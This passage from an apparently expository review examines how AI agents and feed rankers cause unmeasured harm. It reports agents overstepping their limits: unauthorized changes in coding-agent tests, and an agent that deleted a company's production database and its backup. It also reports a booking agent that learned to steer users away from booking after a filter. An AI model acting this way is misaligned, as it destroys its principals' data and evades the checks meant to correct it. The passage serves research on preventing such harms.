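Qu and colleagues tested this directly by removing from each scenario only the paragraph that stated what the agent was allowed to touch. In 76 paired scenarios with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share of runs with a violation rose from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, and from zero to 17.1% with GLM-4.6. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in the main set of scenarios, which varied several other features at random, it was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6.

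SABench instructed every model to ask a short question if a request was ambiguous, but in more than a third of the ambiguous runs the models guessed instead. Rewarding finished tasks could teach this habit if a question earns nothing and a lucky guess earns full marks. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require training one model with credit for questions and another without. In a smaller trial with three models, instructions that required confirmation cut unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but the models also reached the goal less often, by 13 to 17 percentage points.

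The evidence on permission is stronger. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, sprang a trap in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, two other products, came in between at 5.4% and 10.4%. The model's training was the same in all four, so something about the surrounding software made most of the difference. Across all models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code. (Its figures leave out runs that hit the time limit, which may flatter it a little.)

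An incident in April 2026 shows how much can depend on the software surrounding a model. PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Qu and colleagues cite an account by Jer Crane of PocketOS, who wrote that the agent deleted the company's production database in nine seconds while working on a migration. There was no prompt for a person to confirm the deletion. The backup was also deleted because it was on the same storage volume as the database.

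A confirmation prompt could have stopped this deletion whatever reward the model had been trained on, and a backup stored elsewhere would have survived it. Some of the data may still be recoverable, because other copies can exist outside the database and the attached backup. Restoring it would reduce the harm but wouldn't mean the agent had a better reason to delete it. The incident also doesn't show why the agent issued the command, which worked because the agent had permission. The cause must lie in an earlier step, in training or in the instructions.

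These explanations are compatible. A vague request makes a harmful action look reasonable, a reward that ignores harm gives the agent no reason to avoid the action, and broad permissions let the agent carry it out. Changing any one of these can reduce the damage, so a successful fix is only weak evidence of what caused the harm.

### Adding the cost to the reward

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, trained some agents with a reward for outcomes alone and others with an added penalty for each harmful step. Fixed rules checked every action, so the harm was visible during training.

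The training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. It makes behaviour in above-average attempts more likely and behaviour in below-average attempts less likely. In this example, there are four attempts, a success earns 1 point and a destructive command loses 1 point. The last three columns show how far each attempt's score is above or below its group's average.

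| Attempt | Outcome only | Outcome and penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds cleanly | +0.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Succeeds destructively | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Fails cleanly | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Fails destructively | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Training on outcomes alone encourages the destructive success as much as the clean one, while training on both signals encourages only the clean success. Under the penalty alone, a clean failure does as well as a clean success, and the easiest way to fail cleanly is to do nothing. Li and Shi observed this in agents trained only on the penalty, which ended up completing no tasks in any of the repeated runs. Their method is more precise than the table because it attaches the penalty to the offending command and scales the two signals separately.

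The penalty can also provide a training signal when every attempt fails, which is common early in training. Scoring by outcome alone would give all the attempts the same score, leaving nothing to learn from. But if one failure was destructive and the others weren't, the penalty gives it a lower score.

The most realistic test used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which agents run real commands on an isolated computer. A small model trained on outcomes alone averaged 3.71 violations per attempt, compared with 0.66 when the penalty was added. The second agent took about 13 productive actions per attempt, compared with about 4 for the first, so it had not become passive. But both agents were poor at the tasks, succeeding in 12% and 10% of attempts respectively, a difference well within the noise. Li and Shi expect the benefit to hold for capable agents but say this still needs testing.

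Success rates were high on simpler tasks in system administration and customer service, where rules required agents, for example, to check a condition before acting or not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained on outcomes alone broke a rule in nearly every attempt, while those trained by the full method broke almost no rules and still completed the tasks.

Besides the penalty, the full method rewards the agent for following a rule and starts with some scripted examples of good behaviour. Results were unreliable without these additions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone. The TerminalBench comparison is between two trained agents, so it doesn't establish whether training on outcomes made the model more destructive than it was before. Williams and colleagues compared models before and after training on approval, and found that training introduced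 the harm. For task success, Li and Shi's results support the weaker conclusion that outcome training leaves in place harms that a visible penalty would largely remove.

Li and Shi wrote the rules by hand, and those for TerminalBench covered recognizable acts such as deleting a whole directory or dropping a database. Training with those penalties would not specifically discourage an agent from emptying the source file in the merging task unless someone had also written a rule against it.

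## Measured proxies for an unobserved cost

Li and Shi could penalize an agent for dropping a database because a program can recognize the command. A feed's log doesn't record lost sleep or growing contempt for the other party, so a platform trying to reduce these harms must measure something related to them. A *cost proxy* is a measurable quantity, such as a survey answer or a count of complaints, used to estimate an unobserved cost. A designer can subtract it from the task reward or limit it. How well this works depends on how closely the proxy tracks the harm, and on whether it still does once the system is trained to lower it.

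### When an early measure can replace a later outcome

Doctors running a cancer trial often measure tumour size because survival takes years to observe. In 1989 Ross Prentice gave a condition for such substitutions. For a feed, let W be the ranking rule a user gets, S the early measures, X what the platform knew about the user beforehand, and Y the user's well-being a year later. The condition, called *surrogacy*, is

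$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

The condition means that once S and X are known, W gives no further information about Y. If two users have the same background and give the same survey answers in the first month, their prospects for the year must be the same, even if one was under the old rule and the other under the new. If the new rule also makes people sleep less, and nothing in S reflects sleep, the condition fails.

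Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use this condition to estimate a long-term effect from a short experiment. They first fit a formula to past data on people whose early measures and later outcomes are both known. The formula predicts the outcome from the early measures and background characteristics, and its prediction is called the *surrogate index*. They then calculate the index for every participant in a short experiment that recorded only the early measures. The estimated long-term effect is the difference in average index between the treatment and control groups.

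Suppose that in past data, each extra point of regret on a monthly survey is associated with 2 points less well-being a year later, and each extra hour of late-night use per week with 1 point less. A new ranking rule raises regret by 0.3 points and late-night use by 0.4 hours a week. Its estimated long-term effect is a loss of 2 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.4 = 1 point of well-being, and the platform has this estimate after a month instead of a year. Besides surrogacy, the calculation requires a fair experiment and *comparability*, meaning that the early measures predict the outcome in the same way in the past data as in the experiment.

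Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of records. They set aside the later outcomes at one site, Riverside, and fitted the index to people at three other sites. The programme actually raised employment in Riverside by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the nine years. An index based on the first three months gave an estimate of 1.1 points, and one based on the first 18 months gave 6.1. Assuming that the average effect over those 18 months would last gave 11.7, which was much too high because the effect faded.

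The complete records also made it possible to test both assumptions. With 18 months of early measures, surrogacy passed a statistical test and comparability failed one, although the estimate was about right. A researcher with only the past data and the short experiment could not have tested either assumption, because neither dataset contains both W and Y. Without assuming surrogacy, the same 18 months of data are consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4.

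### Where the condition fails

Surrogacy can fail when a hidden factor affects both the early measure and the long-term outcome, even if the whole effect of a change passes through the early measure. For example, users with a lot of free time watch more this week and are also more likely to be around next year, so past data exaggerate how much extra watching improves retention. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change can then raise engagement but lower retention, which statisticians call the *surrogate paradox*. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) is one attempt to correct for hidden factors of this kind.

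Optimizing for the proxy causes a different failure. Athey and colleagues imagine an index built on clicks, using past data on informative adverts, where people who clicked often went on to buy. The index would give a high score to a clickbait advert that sells nothing. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error. An industry participant quoted by Sigerson and colleagues similarly warned that engagement on day 7 may predict engagement on day 60 only until somebody starts sending a notification every seven days.

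In the Netflix experiments analyzed in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), decisions at two weeks and two months agreed 95% of the time, but the two-week index identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that were clearly beneficial at two months. Overall agreement can be high because most changes do little and both measures reflect that. For someone looking for a rare harm, the share of real effects that the proxy catches matters more than overall agreement.

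A surrogate index can still work better than optimizing early results directly. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a policy trained on predicted 18-month revenue detectably beat the status quo, while one trained directly on the first six months of revenue did not. But building the index requires past data that include the outcome itself. Every company records revenue, but for many hidden harms no such data exist, so choosing a proxy is a matter of judgement.

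### What platforms measure

Much of what is publicly known about these choices comes from a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues held with 18 participants, most of them from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms were already surveying users about individual posts, with questions such as "Is this post worth your time?" Few users see such a question, so the platforms train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and real answers. With that correlation, a post whose predicted score is two standard deviations above average would be expected to score only about 0.4 standard deviations above average in real answers.

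Weak predictions can still be useful across a whole feed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Survey wording matters a great deal, and participants often got different results from asking whether a post makes *you* angry and whether it would make *people* angry. Surveys also miss harms that users don't recognize, as with the chatbot users who adopted false beliefs and still rated the conversations highly.

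Platforms can collect complaints and clicks on "hide" buttons at no extra expense, but few people use these options. A 2022 Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A model trained to predict dislikes still reduced "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Some users report posts to suppress their opponents, so platforms cap these signals or give less weight to users they distrust. Inaction is also hard to interpret. Only 0.72% of Meta's users hid the number of likes when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left it hidden when that was the default.

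Paid raters, or models trained on their labels, can score the quality of a post directly. The same score applies to every viewer, which is a problem when the harm depends on who is watching. Cunningham and colleagues mention diet videos, which may be fine for most people but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

Another signal, sometimes called *bridging*, is approval from people who usually disagree. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with a politically mixed audience tended to have much higher quality than comments with a politically uniform audience. Twitter used the same idea to choose which user-written corrections to show. Bridging targets divisive content, so there is no reason to expect it to catch a habit-forming video that both sides enjoy.

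Some platforms keep a *holdout group*, users who don't get a change for months or years, and compare them with everyone else. This can reveal slow harms, but only in outcomes that somebody measures. After Facebook began rewarding "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, it surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a six-month holdout group. This is weak evidence that the change did no harm, because ranking changes typically move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations. A simple comparison needs about 6,300 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 reliably, or about 39,000 for 0.02. Platforms have had more success with narrow questions, such as whether strangers have sent teenagers unwanted messages.

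### Language models as harm scorers

At the time of the workshop, the idea that generative AI could rate content more cheaply than people was mostly speculation. Outside researchers have since tested it on real feeds, using browser extensions that don't need a platform's permission.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 participants during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model scored each political post on eight factors, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The experiment's browser extension treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of the eight, according to the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic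 Attitudes* (2024). Such posts made up about a tenth of the average feed.

The first three days were a baseline. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts down the feed for some participants and added more hostile posts for others. Each of these groups had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

| Effect compared with control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
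|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0–100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed, 0–100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The survey afterwards showed no detectable effect on anger or sadness. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the lasting effect on warmth could be very small. But the two experiments moved warmth in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be a surprising coincidence if hostile posts had no effect. The design also properly tests the language model's scores of posts as a proxy, because the researchers judged success by asking people how they felt.

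The improvement seems to have come with some loss of engagement. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, but ScienceBlog, describing the published results, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts overall.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, much longer trial that changed the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of people who used those sites on a computer. The trial randomly assigned 9,386 people to the usual ranking or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. All five alternatives used language-based classifiers to promote or add posts, such as compassionate posts or news from politically varied sources.

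On average, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. They narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. Three of the ten preregistered outcomes showed significant effects, so some caution about the smallest effects is reasonable.

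The third significant result was a decline of 0.038 standard deviations in reported user experience. Adding news reduced hostility by 0.044 but worsened experience by 0.068. Promoting constructive posts while demoting toxic ones reduced hostility by 0.042 without significantly worsening experience. A platform that tracked only hostility would have seen almost no difference between these two feeds. The feed of posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value had no significant effect on hostility by itself.

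An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network, gave researchers more control because they built the feeds themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week trial with 2,000 users around the 2024 election. One feed demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, so its users, as expected, saw less toxic content than those with an engagement-based feed. The more useful findings are that these users also judged more accurately how others felt about toxic posts and, after the election, enjoyed the platform more.

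These trials provide good evidence that a language model can identify posts that do some harm. But people wrote those posts for the platforms' usual ranking, so they had no reason to learn what the classifiers missed. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to work better than their trial because writers would adapt by being more constructive. Some might, but others would find hostile posts that score well.

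### Ten harmful posts in a hundred

Suppose ten of the 100 posts in a feed are harmful. Eight are insults, which people complain about. The other two promote a fake investment, and nobody complains about them because the victims haven't yet noticed that their money is gone. People therefore complain about 80% of the harmful posts, which makes complaints look like a good proxy for harm.

The platform now trains its ranker with a heavy penalty for complaints. The ranker replaces the eight insults with the most engaging posts that don't draw complaints. If those are eight more adverts for the fake investment, measured harm has fallen from eight to zero, but ten of the 100 posts are still harmful.

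How bad the outcome is depends on what fills the empty places. If a share h of the replacements are harmful in ways that nobody complains about, the number of harmful posts after the change is

$$2+8h$$

If all the replacements are harmless, the new feed has 2 harmful items, so the penalty has achieved most of what the platform wanted. If a quarter of the replacements are harmful (h = 1/4), the feed has 4, and if all of them are, it has 10. Total harm can rise even when the number of harmful items doesn't. If an insult does 1 unit of harm and a fake investment does 3, the original feed of 8 insults and 2 fake investments does 8 + 6 = 14 units, while a new feed with 10 fake investments does 30.

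The change has also broken the surrogacy condition. A feed can have no complaints because its posts are harmless or because it was trained to avoid complaints, and the complaint count is the same in both cases. Knowing how the ranker was trained would therefore now help predict the harm, even when the complaint count is known. Williams and colleagues' booking agent is a real example. After a filter removed false confirmations from its training data, it learned to steer users away from booking.

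### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is to measure the harm again after deployment, using a method that doesn't depend on complaints. Reviewers could check a random sample of the posts that users now see. If a tenth of the posts are harmful, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, a similar chance requires a sample of about 30,000. The reviewers must also be able to recognize a fraud that its victims missed.

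Taking new measurements of delayed harms requires long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues' participants thought that running even a few was often worth the engineering work and withholding improvements from some users. Existing long experiments may make a proxy look more reliable than it is, because companies usually stop obviously bad changes early and so have more evidence on how well early measures predict benefits than on how well they predict damage. Results also go out of date, and an index learned from notifications may mislead a team that applies it to ranking.

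A platform can also keep one proxy out of training and use it only for checking. For instance, it could penalize the ranker for complaints and separately ask a random sample of users whether they have lost money to a scam. But the ranker then can't learn from the survey answers, and training on them might have prevented more harm.

The separation is hard to maintain. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish measures in the ranking formula from those that teams use to decide which changes to launch. A survey left out of the formula still shapes the system if staff launch whichever version gets the best answers. Even if 20 versions are equally harmful, the one with the best survey result will look about 1.9 standard errors better than average by luck. A second survey after launch, with a new sample of users, corrects for this.

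Using several proxies helps most when they miss different things. If complaints miss 20% of harmful posts and a language model misses 30%, together they miss 6% when their errors are independent, but 20% when the model also misses everything that complaints miss. Adding proxies can also increase false alarms. If each proxy wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, removing every post that either one flags can remove up to 10% of harmless posts. A ranker choosing from millions of posts may still find many harmful ones that both proxies miss.

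Somebody also has to decide how much each proxy counts. In Stray and colleagues' study, adding news to people's feeds slightly reduced hostility but increased bad experiences, and their data don't show how much bad experience a small drop in hostility is worth. When all the proxies are supposed to predict the same later outcome, past experiments can supply the weights, but learning them from experiments alone takes at least as many long experiments as there are proxies, and many companies don't have enough. Sigerson and colleagues' participants generally preferred a simple measure anyway, because staff stop trusting an index when nobody can explain why it moved.

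## Inferring costs from human behaviour and existing conditions

Complaint counts and surveys require someone to decide in advance what to measure. People also give evidence of what they want to avoid when they take a longer route, prefer one recording of a robot to another, write a reward with certain situations in mind, or keep a room in a certain condition. An algorithm can infer a cost from this evidence, but it needs a correct account of how the evidence arose.

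### When a skilled person passes up reward

The robot with the vase in its path earns 6 points for the straight route and 4 for the detour. Suppose an experienced porter carrying boxes across the same room always takes the detour. The porter gives up 2 points per trip, probably because something on the straight route is worth avoiding.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a rule. They assume that a demonstrator knows the reward and usually, but not always, picks a path that earns a lot of it. The probability of an allowed path ξ is

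$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z}$$

where R(ξ) is the path's task reward and Z is the sum of e^R over all allowed paths. If both routes are allowed, the porter takes the detour with a probability of about 12%, and three detours in a row have a chance of about 1 in 590. If a constraint rules out the straight route, the detour's probability is 1. The rule picks the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable, so it rules out paths that would have earned a lot and that nobody took.

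*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* means inferring constraints from demonstrations. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual loop, in which the algorithm trains a policy on the task reward, forbids a region that the policy enters but the demonstrators avoid, and repeats these steps until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. Most such algorithms assume the task reward is known, because different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour (*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022).

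Many constraints fit the data even when the reward is known. The porter's detour is consistent with a ban on the vase's tile, on the whole middle of the room, or on every tile the porter never stepped on. Without a limit on the number of constraints, Scobee and Sastry's rule would choose the last of these, and the robot could then only copy the porter. They therefore add one constraint at a time, starting with the one that improves the fit most, and stop when the next would improve it only slightly. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed, and adds a term to the network's training that favours classifying actions as allowed.

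Their experiments show why a small set is useful. They learned a constraint from a simulated robot that had to stay out of one area, then used it to train two other robots, one with a different body and task and the other with two disabled legs. Both matched expert performance. Constraints from two comparison methods also prevented violations, but robots trained with them earned less reward than robots trained with no constraint, apparently because the constraints forbade too much.

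The drawback is that this approach treats places as allowed if the demonstrators had no reason to enter them. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have moved that way. A robot with a different destination might make the banned move.

Demonstrations also contain little information about how bad a harm is. If the porter always picks the better route, the detours show only that the harm of breaking the vase is greater than 2. A penalty of 2.1 would explain them, although the real harm is 5. In a bigger room where the detour takes 8 steps and earns 2, a robot with that penalty goes through the vase, because 6 − 2.1 is more than 2. The straight route is really worth only 6 − 5 = 1, so this is a mistake. A ban on breaking the vase would prevent it, but would also make the robot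 take a detour of 20 steps that earns −10, when breaking the vase would be much better. Liu and colleagues use a similar example to show that penalties and constraints can fit the same demonstrations but lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

### SafeQIL

Papadopoulos and Vouros designed their algorithm, SafeQIL, for observable rewards and unobservable costs. It treats states unlike those in the demonstrations as probably unsafe instead of trying to recover a constraint.

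SafeQIL is based on Q-learning, which estimates the total reward, Q(s, a), that will follow each action a in each state s. A classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrators' states from those the learner reaches by itself, and gives each state a probability φ of belonging with the demonstrations. The learner receives a weighted mix of the task reward and log φ, with more weight on the task reward when φ is higher. Log φ is a penalty that grows as states become less familiar, from about −0.7 when φ is 0.5 to −4.6 when φ is 0.01.

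SafeQIL also caps the value of unfamiliar states. It looks up the most similar state in the demonstrations and estimates the value Q̂ of what the demonstrator did there. Training then minimizes

$$\big(\max(Q(s,a),\hat{Q})-\hat{Q}\big)^2$$

If the learner values an unfamiliar action at 12 and Q̂ is 9, this term is 9, and training lowers the learner's estimate. If the learner values the action at 7, the term is zero. The learner therefore shouldn't value an untried shortcut above the most similar action a person took.

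Papadopoulos and Vouros object that earlier methods score whole paths by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, so a path of 100 steps that are each 95% likely to be safe scores only 0.6%. SafeQIL scores each step separately, so a learner that has left familiar states can still gain by returning to them.

The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated robot tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and 40 demonstrations that a person recorded with a keyboard. VICRL, one of the comparison methods, infers a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each cell below gives the average task reward, then the average cost, which none of the algorithms had access to.

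| Task | Human | Trained on reward only | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 |

Compared with training on reward only, SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% on the first task and by 77% to 93% on the others. It also earned much less reward, and its reward was negative on the last two tasks. The human caused no harm on any task and earned more than SafeQIL on three of them, so the algorithm learned only part of what the demonstrations contained. The results are noisy. Each is an average over three training runs, and the cost of 70 on the button task has a standard deviation of 73.

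On the first task, most of the algorithm's safety seems to come from the penalty for unfamiliar states. When Papadopoulos and Vouros removed the penalty, the average cost rose to 45, close to the 49 of training on reward only. When they removed the cap, the average cost was 29, slightly lower than with it, though the runs varied more.

More demonstrations generally made results worse. With eight times as many on the first task, SafeQIL's cost at the high end of its range slightly exceeded that of training on reward alone. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the demonstrator's habits drifted over several days of recording, leading to conflicting actions in similar states. They haven't tested this explanation, but the other methods mostly got worse too, which suggests that the data were at least part of the cause.

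### Comparisons and corrections

People can often judge a task they couldn't perform. Li and colleagues ask them to compare pairs of recorded runs and to label each run safe or unsafe. A standard model of such comparisons, named after Bradley and Terry, gives each run a cost score Ĉ and assumes that people prefer run 1 to run 2 with probability

$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\hat{C}(1)-\hat{C}(2)}}$$

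Li and colleagues set the border between safe and unsafe at a score of zero, so the learned constraint is that the average score must not exceed zero.

Comparisons show which run is worse but not by how much. Suppose the true limit is an average cost of 2, and nine runs out of ten have a cost of 0 while the tenth has a cost of 50. The average is 5, which is over the limit. A model that scores the nine safe runs at −1 and the bad one at 3 has ranked and labelled every run correctly, but its average score is −0.6, so the policy passes. Li and colleagues expect such lopsided costs to be common, because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to hit another.

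Their remedy, called a *dead zone*, trains the model to score unsafe runs above some positive number δ instead of just above zero. If δ is 10 and the bad run's score rises to 13, the average becomes 0.4 and the policy fails, as it should. Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives high costs more weight, and report better safety and reward than earlier methods on simulated benchmarks. But they don't prove that the extra weight is the right amount. If the bad run's true cost were 15, the true average would be an acceptable 1.5, and the model with δ = 10 would wrongly reject the policy. The comparisons and labels would be the same in both cases, so somebody still has to supply information about the size of the harm.

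*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method that learns a penalty from feedback and sets a limit, called the *slack*, on how much task reward the system may give up to avoid that penalty. Among all policies whose task reward is within the slack of the best possible, the system chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty. The vase robot needs a slack of 2, because the best route that spares the vase earns 2 less task reward than the best route overall. With a slack of 1.9, it breaks the vase however large the penalty. The slack makes the loss of task reward predictable, but setting it too small makes the feedback useless.

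Researchers compared several kinds of feedback in two simulated worlds, one where a robot pushing a box may dirty a rug and one where a car may splash pedestrians.

- Corrections, in which a person stops the robot and names a better action, reduced harm with the fewest samples, but someone has to watch all the time.
- Approving or rejecting randomly chosen actions also worked well after about 500 queries. Strict reviewers reject mild and severe harms alike, which is a handicap when the robot can't avoid both, and lenient reviewers let mild harms through.
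- Demonstrations were less reliable, even in large numbers, because they contain no information about states the demonstrator never visited. The method also treats any action that differs from the demonstrator's as harmful, though several actions may be fine.

All of these methods worked much less well when the robot's description of the world omitted the relevant feature. A robot that doesn't record whether it is on a rug gets a rejection in one place and an approval in another, with no way to tell the two places apart. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict the method to harms that are immediate and not catastrophic, so it would not suit a viewing habit that takes months to form. (If rug covers the whole floor, feedback can't remove the harm either, and they suggest letting a person rearrange the room.)

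### The written reward as evidence of intent

A designer who writes a reward usually has particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. She tests it on lawns and dirt paths, but the robot later encounters lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If the robot takes the reward literally, it has no reason to avoid the lava.

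Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she truly values in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde{w}\mid w^*,\tilde{M})\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\text{true value under } w^*\text{ of behaviour trained on }\tilde{w}\text{ in }\tilde{M}]\big)$$

Here w̃ is the reward she wrote, w* is the reward she intended, M̃ is the training environment, and β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Because the training environment had no lava, a reward that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour as the one she wrote. Her choice of reward is therefore no evidence that she is indifferent to lava.

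Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to breaking the vase causing 0 or 5 points of harm. The designer could have included a penalty for breakage in the reward but left it out. If the training room had no vase, the omission is no evidence about the harm, so the probabilities stay equal. The expected harm is then 2.5 points, which lowers the value of the straight route from 6 to 3.5, so the robot takes the detour, which is worth 4.

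If there was a vase in the training room, the same method gives the opposite answer. A designer who knew and cared about the vase would rarely have omitted a penalty for breaking it, so with β = 1, the robot becomes 95% confident that breaking the vase is harmless and goes straight through it. That conclusion is correct if the designer watched the vase, but badly wrong if the designer checked only whether the box arrived. Inverse reward design therefore suits harms that first appear after training. It suits a feed trained on clicks poorly, because any harm to viewers was already happening during training and nobody measured it.

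Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, combining it with planning that avoids options of uncertain value. The robot avoided lava even when the designer had built no lava detector, and did substantially better than a robot that optimised its reward as written. The same caution would also make a robot avoid an unfamiliar but harmless surface.

### What an intact vase shows

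*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) shows how to infer people's preferences from the state of the environment they have been acting in, without demonstrations or feedback. For example, if people have been walking around a room with a fragile vase in the middle and the vase is still intact, they have probably been taking care not to break it.

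For each candidate set of preferences, their algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have led to the present state. It then picks the preferences that make the present state most likely. Suppose that someone has crossed the room three times and chooses routes in the way Scobee and Sastry assume. The probability that the vase is still intact is about 0.2% if the person doesn't care about it, and about 86% if they count a breakage as 5 points of harm. An intact vase is therefore about 500 times as likely if the person is careful.

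The method can also identify changes that people want. In one of the paper's simulated worlds, one of two batteries was missing and a toy train was running. The robot inferred that someone wanted the train to run and used the other battery when the train needed it. In another world, the robot saw apples in a basket and picked more, although its task reward was zero.

The method failed when a vase stood far from the person's usual route but directly on the robot's. A person taking the usual route would have left the vase intact whether or not they cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that they did, and the robot walked through it. This happened when the robot knew where the person had started. If the robot is unsure of the starting point, it also considers pasts in which the vase was at risk.

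Shah and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume, as they do, that the robot knows exactly how its world works and that researchers choose by hand which features it considers. But the inference requires knowing how the world works. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. The carpet suggests that people avoid walking on it, but only if footprints would have lasted and nobody cleaned or replaced it yesterday.

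### Ignorance, habit and ability

Behaviour reveals a cost only if the person knew about the harm and could have acted differently. Suppose a routing system learns from delivery drivers who cut through a residential street and have never heard the residents complain. Scobee and Sastry's method can't forbid the street, because it rules out any constraint that even one demonstration violates. SafeQIL's classifier would treat the street as familiar and therefore safe. More data from the same drivers would strengthen the error. Comparisons have the same weakness when the reviewer can't see the damage. For example, a reviewer who sees only the merged file will approve a coding agent's work even if the agent emptied the source file.

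Habits cause the opposite mistake. Scobee and Sastry recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. Their algorithm found the obstacle but also inferred three constraints where there was no obstacle. In Shah and colleagues' vase room, the robot inferred a slight preference for carpets because the usual paths crossed them. Such mistakes mostly reduce reward. Demonstrators with different habits help expose them. For example, if each of five people has a 30% chance of avoiding a harmless street out of habit, all five avoid it only 0.2% of the time. This calculation assumes that the habits are independent, but five drivers trained by the same instructor may all avoid the same harmless street.

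People may also avoid an action because they can't do it. Scobee and Sastry deliberately count physical limits as constraints, so a constraint inferred from a car that never exceeds some acceleration may reflect a rule or a weak engine. The difference matters when the learner can do things that people can't. A coding agent could submit 500 changes to a shared project overnight, which no programmer has ever done. If its reward counts submissions, an algorithm that assumes programmers could have done the same will infer a ban. This protects reviewers from being overwhelmed, but the same reasoning would ban running 500 harmless tests. An algorithm that accounts for programmers' limits has no evidence either way, so if it chooses the smallest set of constraints, it will allow the 500 submissions. Asking people to compare outcomes works better here, since a reviewer can prefer 5 submissions to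 500 without being able to write either.

### When existing conditions are already harmful

Shah and colleagues assume that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is reasonable for a living room with one owner, but much less so for a street that navigation apps have filled with traffic. An algorithm that treated the traffic as evidence of what people want would infer that residents don't mind it, when in fact they have no way to stop it.

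Existing conditions can mislead even when everyone affected helped to create them. An algorithm could reasonably take the college students' use of TikTok as evidence that they wanted it to stay. The researchers learned otherwise because they asked about switching it off for the whole campus, which no student could choose alone.

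## Penalizing change to the environment

An impact penalty doesn't require recordings, comparisons or corrections from people. It relies on the idea that people have already arranged the world largely to suit themselves, a premise Shah and colleagues used to infer preferences. If the premise holds, a change that the task doesn't need is more likely to be bad than good, and a robot can avoid many harms by leaving things as they are.

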